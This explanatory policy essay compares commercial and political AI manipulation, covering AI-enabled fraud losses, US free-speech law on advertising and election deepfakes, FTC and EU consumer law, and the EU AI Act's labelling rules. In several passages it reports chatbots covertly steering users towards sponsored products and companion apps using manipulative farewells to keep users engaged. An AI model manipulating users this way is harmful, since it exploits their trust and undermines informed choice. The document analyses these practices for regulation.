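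Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. In the typical cryptocurrency version, according to the FBI, the scammer makes contact through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app and moves the conversation to a messaging service. There the victim meets supposed experts, puts money into a fake trading platform and sees fake profits, which encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, and then disappear. AI lets scammers hold thousands of conversations that each look different, and produce videos in which a celebrity or chief executive appears to endorse the investment.

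Victims recover little of this money. Cryptocurrency featured in about three-quarters of the AI-related losses, and such payments are hard to reverse. Some victims lose money a second time to criminals who offer to recover the first loss.

The FBI's 4% could understate or overstate what AI adds. Victims often don't know that a scammer used AI, and the FBI sees a sign of this in the gap between $632 million and the $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams. The figure could also be too high, because a scammer with a good script and a stolen photograph would have deceived some of the people whose complaints mention AI anyway.

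Unreported losses make the totals larger. People reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), congressional testimony by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. That figure cannot be added to the FBI's, because the FBI's complaints feed into the FTC's database. The FTC estimates that the true cost in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, since few victims complain. The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148 billion and that of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's corresponding figures, so the AI estimate appears to assume that victims of AI-enabled fraud are as unlikely to report it as other victims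 are.

If content is classified by its purpose, an investment scam is as clearly commercial as a shoe advertisement. Such scams often appear as advertisements, and consumer agencies consider them their responsibility. In an announcement from the FTC (2026), its head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, said that fraud undermines competitive markets built on truthful information. But the FBI's figures also include crimes that do not fit this category, such as extortion, which works by threat, and data breaches, which may involve no persuasion.

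There are two reasons to keep fraud separate. It is already illegal with or without AI, unlike a lawful chatbot that quietly favours a sponsor's loan. Scammers also won't obey a rule to label AI content, so extending a transparency rule to commercial messages would do little about these losses directly. Fraud is strong evidence that people can lose a great deal through commercial manipulation, but much weaker evidence that transparency rules miss the larger harm by leaving commerce out. Anyone who counts criminals on the commercial side should also count foreign influence operations on the political side, since their operators ignore labelling rules too.

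### The strongest case for each side

People who think politics carries the greater risk can point out that some losses outlast the next election. Voters can remove a government, but they can't undo a war, and a judge may serve for decades after the government that appointed them has gone. A government that wins through manipulation can also weaken the agencies that pursue fraud, while a manipulated purchase has no comparable effect on elections. The weakness of this argument is that nobody has measured the chance of these very large losses, and the 2024 elections suggest that it was small for the AI of that time.

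The argument that commercial content is riskier is that sellers always have an incentive to manipulate and can quickly learn what works. In most of OpenAI's ad campaigns, advertisers already pay by the click or have their ads automatically optimised for a chosen outcome. An advertiser can find out within days which message sells, whereas a political campaign gets a real result only once, on polling day. The Center for Humane Technology (2025), a US campaign group, argues that an AI system rewarded for advertising revenue would develop manipulative methods that no engineer designed. It gives the example of a young woman who asks a chatbot how to impress at a job interview and gets advice about clothes. She can't tell whether clothes matter most or whether fashion retailers pay more than career coaches. Chatbots also collect information about people's debts, illnesses and loneliness, so the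 people with most to lose may be the easiest to target. OpenAI bans ads in such conversations, but it relies mainly on automated review to enforce the ban and concedes that no review system is perfect.

The practice customers should get from frequent buying and the trade bad sellers should lose are also weaker defences than they look. Most e-book shoppers didn't notice they were being steered, and users were no more inclined to abandon a companion app when it used the farewell tactic that kept them longest.

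In the United States, the comparison depends heavily on whether fraud is counted as commercial manipulation. AI-related fraud at the level reported in 2025 would cost $3.6 billion over four years. If a manipulated presidential election cost each of about 340 million residents $1,000 over the same period, the total would be $340 billion. The expected losses would then be equal if AI had about a 1% chance of deciding the election for the worse candidate, or about 7% using the Consumer Federation's estimate of unreported fraud. Without fraud, only ordinary commercial steering remains. The experiments give no dollar total for it, but a much smaller chance of deciding the election might then be enough to make the political risk greater.

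## How courts and consumer agencies separate commercial from political speech

American lawmakers have far more power over commercial content than over political content, whichever carries the greater risk. A state can ban a misleading advertisement for a loan but seldom one for a candidate, because the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than commercial advertising, and false political statements share much of that protection. Similarly, consumer agencies in the US, the EU and the UK can act when an AI system deceives buyers but have little authority when one deceives voters.

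### Why advertising gets weaker protection

In the early 1970s Virginia punished pharmacists who advertised the prices of prescription drugs. Patients had no easy way to learn that an antibiotic priced at $9 in one pharmacy cost $1.20 in another nearby. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), its first clear ruling that the Constitution protects even speech that only proposes a sale.

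The justices added that this protection could be weaker than that of political speech. An advertiser knows the product it sells well, so it can check its claims more easily than a reporter or political commentator can. Advertising is also hard to deter, because businesses need it to make a profit, whereas someone with a political opinion may keep quiet to avoid a lawsuit. Two years later, in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association*, the Court gave another reason: if judges had to protect advertisements and political speech equally, they might end up protecting both less.

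These reasons fit a sales chatbot fairly well. The maker of a sleep tablet knows its side effects, and would keep advertising even if a rule made it disclose them. But a campaign chatbot's warning that the other party will stop a pension is a prediction that nobody can check before polling day.

But Alex Kozinski, then a federal judge, and Stuart Banner objected in *Who's Afraid of Commercial Speech?* (1990) that plenty of noncommercial speech is just as easy to verify and just as hard to deter. A candidate's voting record is public, and candidates want to win as badly as companies want to sell. The Court's reasons also concern how safely a government can regulate each kind of speech, not how much harm each kind does, so weaker protection for advertising is not evidence that advertising is more dangerous.

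### What counts as commercial speech

Many messages do more than propose a sale. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983), a condom maker wanted to mail pamphlets to households, but a federal law banned mailing unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives. One pamphlet discussed sexually transmitted disease for eight pages and named the company only at the end. The Supreme Court noted that the pamphlets were advertisements, that they referred to a product and that the company had an economic motive for mailing them. None of these features would have been enough alone, but together they made the pamphlets commercial speech, even though they also discussed a public issue. The company still won, because the law kept accurate information from people who could use it.

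By this reasoning, the oil company's advertisement against a carbon tax is political because it offers no product, and the one for "climate-friendly" petrol is commercial. American courts protect a company's political speech about as strongly as a citizen's, so the sender's identity does not by itself determine whether an advertisement is political or commercial.

The hardest cases involve companies defending their reputations. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of profiting from underpaid and mistreated workers in Asian factories. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike under the state's consumer laws, alleging that the replies contained false statements. The lower courts dismissed the case because they saw Nike's replies as part of a public debate.

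In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court voted 4–3 to revive a false-advertising lawsuit over Nike's replies to critics of its suppliers' labor conditions. It called the replies commercial because Nike was a business, its audience included customers, and it was making factual claims about its own operations that it could easily verify. The dissenting judges objected that this handicapped Nike in the debate, because it could be sued over a mistake while its critics could exaggerate freely. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without a decision, and the parties settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether Nike's statements were true.

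Under *Kasky v. Nike*, one conversation with a company's chatbot can contain both kinds of speech. If an oil company's chatbot told a Californian that the company had halved its emissions, the claim would be commercial speech, and a false figure could break consumer law. If the chatbot then argued that a carbon tax would destroy jobs, that argument would be political speech.

The boundary is also uncertain when the speaker is an advocacy group. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard arguments about clinics and nonprofits that promote a treatment to "reverse" the abortion pill. California considers the advertisements misleading under its consumer laws, while the groups claim First Amendment protection (Bloomberg Government, *Abortion Pill 'Reversal' Poses Commercial Speech Issue on Appeal*, 2025).

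### What a government may ban or require

On 20 June 1980 the Supreme Court decided two cases about New York electricity companies. Consolidated Edison had put leaflets favouring nuclear power in its customers' bills, and the state's Public Service Commission responded by banning inserts on controversial public questions. Central Hudson wanted to advertise electricity, but the commission had banned advertising that encouraged people to use more of it. Both companies won, but the Court treated the leaflets as political speech and the advertising as commercial speech.

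For restrictions on political speech, judges normally apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that its rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few rules pass. For restrictions on advertising, judges use the four steps from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission*:

1. The advertisement must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails this step, the government may ban it.
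2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting the advertisement.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must be no more extensive than the interest requires. In 1989 the Court relaxed this step to a reasonable fit, so a government does not have to find the mildest possible rule.

New York's ban served a substantial interest in saving energy, but it failed the fourth step because it also covered advertisements for devices that would have reduced energy use.

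A false claim that a discount on sleep tablets ends at midnight fails the first step, so a state can ban chatbots from making one. A ban on chatbots recommending any supplement would also cover accurate recommendations, so the state would have to justify it. Protecting health is a substantial interest, but requiring chatbots to mention side effects would serve it with a much smaller restriction, so the ban would probably fail.

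The weaker protection for commercial speech can still defeat a law. In July 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against California's limits on gun-related advertising, according to *9th Circuit Panel Upholds Injunction in Junior Sports v. Bonta* (2025), an account by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, of its own case.

Governments have the most freedom when they require a business to add facts. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. A business has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about its own services, so a state may require it to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement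 is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited this leniency. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that the *Zauderer* test did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is controversial. California also required unlicensed centres to say in their advertising that they had no licence. The Court found this too burdensome because a billboard reading "Choose Life" might need a 29-word notice in up to 13 languages.

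Courts are still deciding how much a company must disclose about its own business. One California law makes large companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and another makes them assess their financial risks from climate change. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, a trial judge applied the most lenient standard to the emissions figures in August 2025, but a stricter one to the risk assessments, because they involve judgements about the future. He expected both laws to survive. In November the Ninth Circuit blocked the risk law during the appeal and left the emissions law in force. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) reports that the dispute at the January hearing was partly over whether the disclosures are purely factual and uncontroversial.

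A label reading "The maker of this tablet paid for this recommendation" would be in a strong legal position because it is short, factual and about the sale itself. A compulsory warning that chatbots may manipulate their users would be easier to challenge, because whether a given chatbot manipulates people is disputed. A label's size also matters. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit rejected a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill 20% of advertisements for sugary drinks.

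### California's ban on election deepfakes

Courts have now applied these principles to state laws on deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered material that falsely appears authentic. Much of the litigation comes from a parody advertisement that Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, posted in July 2024. In the video, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, he labelled it as parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, condemned it and then signed two bills on deceptive election content.

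California's AB 2839 prohibited realistic fake audio or video of a candidate or elected official that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment that could falsely undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such material could sue. Satire was lawful only if it was labeled as manipulated.

Judge John Mendez struck down California's AB 2839 on 29 August 2025. He found in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) that the law treated messages differently based on their subject, viewpoint and speaker. It banned deepfakes that harmed a candidate but not ones that flattered her, and it let candidates post deepfakes of themselves if they added a label. California argued that the law resembled existing bans on defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that those bans require real harm, while AB 2839 covered content that was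 only likely to cause harm. In 2012, the Supreme Court had struck down a law against lying about military medals, holding that the Constitution can protect even deliberate lies.

California and its opponents agreed that strict scrutiny applied. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He cited robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But he found that California had not tried less restrictive means, such as fact-checking, education campaigns and existing law on defamation, privacy and copyright. The state could also have limited the ban to lies that interfere with voting, or to provably false statements about when, where and how to vote.

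The compulsory label on satire also failed. California wanted Mendez to apply the easier standard for campaign finance disclosures, under which the Supreme Court has let governments require political advertisements to name their sponsors. Mendez refused because a rule that makes someone add words to noncommercial speech faces strict scrutiny, even if it only promotes transparency. The label would also have filled the whole screen in many videos, and it "would kill the joke". He found the law too vague as well, since the state's lawyer took no position on whether it covered the Harris video.

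California appealed on 19 September 2025, but it does not appear to be challenging this ruling. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), from lawyers for several of the challengers, lists only questions about the other law, AB 2655, which required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez struck down AB 2655 under Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so he did not rule on the free speech arguments. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the state asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655 in January 2026.

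One of the challengers' experts in that case found that political deepfakes have small or undetectable effects on beliefs compared with false text, and the state's expert conceded that research on the question was limited. Stronger evidence of harm might not have saved AB 2839, though. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections but struck the law down because milder measures were available.

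His order binds California only in its dealings with Kohls and two other plaintiffs, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree. In principle the state could still enforce AB 2839 against someone else, although that person could make the same arguments.

### Minnesota's ban and the question of delay

Minnesota's law makes it a crime to share a deepfake in the run-up to an election without the consent of the person it depicts, if the sharer intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks it can lose the nomination or the office. Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the Harris video after Elon Musk reposted it without a parody label.

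The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and its neighbours, ruled against Kohls and Franson on 9 February 2026 without deciding whether the law is constitutional. Chief Judge Steven Colloton explains in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026) that Kohls could not sue, because he had labelled his videos as parody and the law covers only videos that a reasonable person would believe. Franson could sue, because she had shared an unlabelled copy that some senior politicians had taken as real. But she had voted for the law and had waited more than sixteen months before asking the court to suspend it. The lower court was entitled to find that this delay undermined her claim of urgency.

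According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), Minnesota can keep enforcing its ban on political deepfakes during the lawsuit. The full court declined to rehear the appeal. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar challenge by X Corp., owner of the social network X. The lower court can still strike down the law at the end of the case.

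Mendez thought that the Harris parody could break California's law unless it carried the exact label the state demanded, while Colloton found that Kohls's own label took it outside Minnesota's law. In their petition for a rehearing, Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the title, not in the video, and that Minnesota's law has no exception for videos with such titles. This matters in practice because a label in a title can disappear when someone else reposts the video, as Musk did.

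### Montana's disclosure rule

Montana chose a milder rule. Within 60 days of an election, a campaign may run AI-made advertisements meant to damage a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive voters only if it discloses that the content is AI-made. In *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications*, the Montana Legislature compared a deepfake to forcing someone to say or do something on video. State senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored the act, told KTVQ that it "just requires disclosure" (*Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*).

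The case began with leaflets from the political committee Accountability in State Government. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), some used AI to show candidates with pride flags and pronoun badges, as a comment on bills the candidates had supported. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. Three candidates filed complaints, and the state's political practices commissioner opened an inquiry. He later said he would dismiss the complaints, but the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, wanted to run more advertisements before the November election.

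On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters blocked Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and Bartel. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and would probably fail strict scrutiny because the state had not tailored it narrowly enough to its interest in protecting elections. The order is preliminary and protects only the committee and Bartel, so other Montana campaigns must still label such advertisements. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that the order let the planned advertising go ahead. AI Challenge Watch, which tracks lawsuits against state AI laws, lists no appeal.

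Montana's loss matters more for AI labelling than California's, because Montana required a label without banning any content. Montana probably can't require this committee to add a line about AI, even though Ohio could require a lawyer to add one about court costs. Part of the problem was that the Montana rule, as described in MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), applied to negative advertisements and so favoured praise over criticism. A state could remove that bias by requiring the same notice on every AI-made political advertisement. Under Mendez's reasoning, strict scrutiny would still apply, because the rule would single out political speech and compel speakers to add words to it.

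Governments can still punish some political deception. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls $6 million under a law against disguising the source of a phone call. That law applies regardless of what the caller says, so it avoids most of the objections that defeated AB 2839.

### The American consumer agency

The FTC gets its authority from a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It looks at the overall impression, so true statements can be deceptive together.

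A practice can be unfair without being deceptive. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 1984 the FTC applied this test to International Harvester, whose petrol tractors could spray burning fuel over the driver when the fuel cap came off. The company had not warned farmers adequately. The commissioners decided that this failure was not deceptive, because it didn't make anything the company had said misleading, but they found it unfair, because drivers could not avoid a danger they didn't know about.

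The FTC also addresses paid recommendations in its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023. Anyone who endorses a product must clearly disclose a connection to the seller, such as a payment, if the audience would not expect it and it might affect how much weight they give the endorsement. In letters to search engine companies in 2002 and 2013, FTC staff warned that paid results could deceive people unless clearly distinguished from ordinary ones. A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's tablet as though on merit raises the same problem.

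None of these powers depends on whether a company used AI. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios then reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). A company's promise to customers that its product is safe is a commercial claim like any other. The inquiry shows how far the agency thinks its authority extends, but the reported demands do not concern steering or advertising, so they give no guidance on paid recommendations.

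The FTC does not check campaign advertisements for truth because they do not sell anything. Federal law also forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' advertisements, so a television station must run a candidate's false claim about an opponent, although it must refuse false claims about products.

### Consumer law in the EU and the UK

The EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers what businesses do to promote or sell products to consumers. It always bans certain practices, such as falsely saying that an offer will end very soon or paying for a better place in search results without clear disclosure. It bans other misleading or aggressive practices if they are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It also gives extra protection to groups who are vulnerable because of age, illness or credulity.

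Some wording in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive comes close to the definition of manipulation. A business distorts consumers' behaviour if it uses a practice to "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision" and thereby changes the decision. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, this combines a harm to the person's reasoning with an effect on what the person does. American deception law centres on misleading claims, so pressure that misleads nobody falls mainly under the unfairness test.

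The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive interprets consumers' decisions broadly enough that continuing to use a service can count as one. The companion apps' manipulative farewells might therefore be illegal in the EU. An American regulator would need to show substantial injury, which would be hard because the farewells delay users only briefly.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't cover political persuasion, because such persuasion isn't connected with selling a product. Separate EU rules require political ads to be labeled as political and to name their sponsor. European lawmakers have more freedom than American ones to regulate political messages, but they have mostly used it to require transparency and have not made anyone check whether campaign claims are true.

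The contrast is clearest in the UK, where the advertising industry's code requires advertisements to be truthful but exempts those whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum. The code still covers a charity's advertisements for a cause outside an election. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, explains the exemption partly on free speech grounds and partly on the grounds that the parties have never agreed to submit to the code and that a ruling on a false claim could easily come after polling day.

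Britain bans political advertising on television and radio, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013). A political party's chatbot on its own website would probably fall outside both the ban and the advertising code, while a shop's chatbot would be subject to the code and to consumer law. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair practices without first going to court.

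These older laws fill part of the gap when AI labelling rules leave out commercial content. If a hotel uses AI to make its rooms look larger in photographs, the pictures mislead guests whether or not they carry an AI label. Consumer law doesn't require an AI label on a picture that shows the rooms accurately, but guests lose little without one. Voters have no general protection of this kind, so an AI label may be the only notice they get that a video is fake. It therefore makes some sense for a labelling rule to cover politics and omit commerce, though US courts are more likely to strike down a rule on political content than one on commercial content.

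### Recommendations that are biased but true

Manipulation through selective information is harder to police under consumer law. The chatbots in the e-book experiment, for example, steered readers mostly without provable falsehoods. Literal truth is no defence in the US or the EU, since the FTC judges the overall impression and the European directive covers deceptive presentation "even if the information is factually correct". But it is hard to identify a misleading point when the chatbot gives opinions. Calling a novel "slow in places", for example, is hard to prove wrong in court.

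The strongest legal argument against such a chatbot is that it presents itself as impartial. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, paid $350,000 to settle an FTC case. The site claimed that payments did not affect its rankings, but the FTC alleged that it sold the best positions to lenders. An operator that calls its chatbot an unbiased adviser while taking money for recommendations would be in a similar position. If it made no such claim, the FTC would have to argue that people reasonably expect impartial advice from a general assistant, so hiding the payment misleads them.

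Disclosure weakens that argument. Suppose the chatbot tells a reader, "The publisher paid us to promote this book," and then undersells the alternatives. The FTC could no longer object that the operator had hidden the payment, but the reader may not realise that it also affected what the chatbot said about the other books. Under the EU directive, a regulator could argue that the operator had left out information she needed or had impaired her ability to make an informed decision. An American regulator could argue that a notice attached to one book falsely implies that the descriptions of the rest are neutral. Both arguments are plausible, but weaker than a case about a false deadline.

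Bias that no outside party pays for is even harder to challenge. A shop's AI assistant may favour the products with the highest profit margins, as human sales staff do, and most customers know that a shop wants to sell them things. If the assistant created no false impression, the FTC would have to argue that the practice was unfair, which requires proof of substantial injury. The agency accepts that small losses to many people can amount to substantial injury, but it would have to show a loss, and the e-book experiment did not find one. The FTC would have a much stronger case if an assistant steered customers towards an overpriced loan.

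Regulators also have to find the bias. Most shoppers in the e-book experiment didn't notice it, so complaints are likely to be rare, and transcripts don't show the operator's instructions. The FTC can demand those instructions, as its subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI suggest, but only after something has drawn its attention to the company. Its ability to recover money is also limited, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that one of the main provisions it sues under does not allow it to obtain refunds for consumers.

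The law is weaker still when a general assistant slants its political answers. If its owner secretly favours a candidate, and every answer is accurate but leaves out the candidate's failures, US courts would probably treat this much like a newspaper's choice of which stories to print and apply strict scrutiny to a law against it. Consumer law might still apply to what the owner tells customers about the product. If the owner sold subscriptions by promising a politically neutral assistant, the promise would be a commercial claim, and the FTC could call it deceptive. An owner that made no such promise would probably break no consumer law, even if the assistant changed many votes.

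## What the AI transparency rules cover and leave out

AI transparency rules require a notice, usually one telling people that they are dealing with an AI or looking at something AI made, whereas consumer law lets regulators act against a misleading sale. Many US state laws on AI transparency cover only elections. The EU's main rule covers both politics and commerce, and its exceptions depend more on whether the content is text or video than on its purpose. None of these rules requires operators to disclose that their chatbots are slanted.

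### Notices and marks under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published two weeks earlier, explain how the Commission interprets the article. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators are likely to follow them. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

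The duties apply to providers, which develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and to deployers, which use one professionally. A campaign that builds its own chatbot is a provider, while an agency that makes a poster with another company's image generator is a deployer.

Providers must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI by the time their first conversation starts. This applies whatever the subject, from a health chatbot that recommends sleep tablets for a sponsor to a campaign chatbot meant to win votes. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough. The chatbot must also identify itself as an AI whenever someone asks what it is.

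A provider can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly. It would apply to a coding assistant for professional developers, but not to a help desk chatbot whose replies customers might take for a person's.

One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations. Its examples include health advice, financial advice, insurance and AI companions, and politics is not on the list. A health chatbot would therefore probably face a stricter disclosure duty than a political candidate's chatbot, although a regulator could treat a political conversation as risky too.

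AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking, buying and negotiating, must also disclose on whose behalf they act. If a supplement maker's agent wrote to customers, it would have to name the maker. It is less clear whether the health chatbot would have to name the tablet maker, because the chatbot formally acts for its operator and the tablet maker only pays the operator. A company could also dispute the requirement, since Article 50 mentions only telling people that they are interacting with an AI.

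Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to prevent steering. The chatbot that moved readers towards sponsored e-books could have disclosed that it was an AI without telling them about the sponsorship.

Providers must also put a machine-readable mark, such as a hidden watermark, in the images, audio, video and text that their systems generate. The requirement is the same for a tablet advertisement and a campaign poster. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The mark can help platforms and researchers find AI material, but people scrolling past will not see it. Article 50 does not require platforms that only carry other people's content to show the mark to users, though the Commission encourages them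 to preserve it.

Another part of Article 50 makes deployers tell people when a system reads their emotions. The Act's definition covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A shop that used cameras to gauge its customers' moods would have to tell them, but a shop whose chatbot inferred from typed messages that a customer was lonely would not.

### Labels on deepfakes

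Deployers must put a visible or audible AI label on any deepfake. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that imitate an existing person, object, place or event closely enough to pass for real. The Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented doctor counts, as does a faked video of a prime minister. The deployer does not have to intend to deceive anyone. It can be enough that some of the foreseeable audience, such as children or older people, would take the content for real.

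The rules have no general exemption for advertising. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include an AI-made celebrity promoting something and an AI image that makes a product look better than it is. A hotel that uses AI to enlarge its rooms in photographs would therefore need to label them and also comply with consumer law. A real car in front of an AI-made landscape needs no label, as long as the advertisement does not mislead people about the car. AI-made mice discussing cheese need no label either, because nobody would think the scene was real.

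A lighter rule applies when a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose the use of AI, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Content that is exclusively commercial, and recognisable as such, does not qualify. The Commission's examples of content that needs the full label are a teleshopping-style video in which simulated customers use a product and a synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product. An evidently fictional advertisement might qualify for the lighter rule, but the law firm Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* stresses that this depends on the individual case.

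Political satire, such as an image mocking a politician's decisions, easily qualifies for lighter disclosure rules than an ordinary sales video does. Under the Commission's reading, the parody of Kamala Harris would need only a discreet notice, provided viewers could tell it was satire. In California, a federal judge found it unconstitutional to require even a label on satire.

People who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity don't have to label them, even if they post them on social media. This exemption leaves a larger gap in politics than in commerce, because many people will make a fake video of a politician out of conviction, but few will advertise a company's sleep tablets without pay. The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from such posts or acts for a campaign.

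### Labels on text

Article 50 also requires a label on AI-made text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission lists politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety among these matters. Ordinary advertising copy and product descriptions need no label unless they make claims about subjects such as health, safety or sustainability. For example, an AI-written description of a running shoe needs no label, but a web page claiming that a tablet puts 90% of users to sleep within 20 minutes and an advertisement for "climate-friendly" petrol probably do.

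The publisher can avoid the label if a competent person reviews the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The review must include checking the facts, so a quick proofread doesn't count. A company or campaign that already has its texts approved can meet these conditions with a little more care. Someone reading about sleep tablets would gain more from the fact-check than from the label.

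The labelling duty does not cover chatbot conversations, because text counts as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. The Commission's example of unpublished text is a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. A campaign that posted an unchecked AI text about pensions on its website would have to label it, but its chatbot could send the same paragraph to a million voters, one at a time, without a label. The missing label matters little to the voters, since the chatbot must already identify itself as an AI. But the chatbot's text also goes out without the review that would have caught a false claim on the website, and the chatbots in the British experiments made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

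### The retailers' request

Retailers tried to narrow the deepfake rule before it took effect. Reid (2026), in *AI-generated ads should be exempt from EU transparency rules, retail association says*, reported for Reuters that EuroCommerce, a trade association whose members include Amazon, H&M, Inditex and Ikea, had asked the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to exempt AI-generated ads. Retailers have a financial reason to want the exemption, as the online retailer Zalando says AI has cut its cost of producing content by 90%. H&M and Zara use AI-made clones of models.

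In a letter dated 18 June 2026, *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency*, EuroCommerce asked that the deepfake label apply only where there was a genuine risk of deception, and not to commercial content that wasn't meant to mislead, such as a picture of a sofa in an AI-made living room. This was less than the headlines suggested, as EuroCommerce did not want to exempt all advertising from the rules. It argued that if every such picture carried a label, shoppers would suffer "disclosure fatigue" and stop noticing labels.

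Other industry groups made similar arguments. EASA (2025), an alliance of Europe's advertising self-regulators, had warned of an "implied truth effect", in which people used to seeing labels assume that unlabelled content is real. It also wanted the rule to cover only identifiable people, places and things, so that a realistic but invented customer would need no label, and it thought advertisements should get the lighter treatment given to creative works. Broadcasters and advertising sales houses argued in egta's *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines* that too many labels would weaken the signal they are meant to send. The software industry group BSA asked the Commission not to treat content as a deepfake if the person shown had agreed to it.

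The Next Web's *Retailers want AI-generated ads exempt from EU transparency rules* cites unnamed transparency advocates, who replied that consumers have a right to know when the faces and voices selling to them are synthetic. They argued that a blanket exemption for advertising would be a loophole in one of the places where AI content is most likely to mislead.

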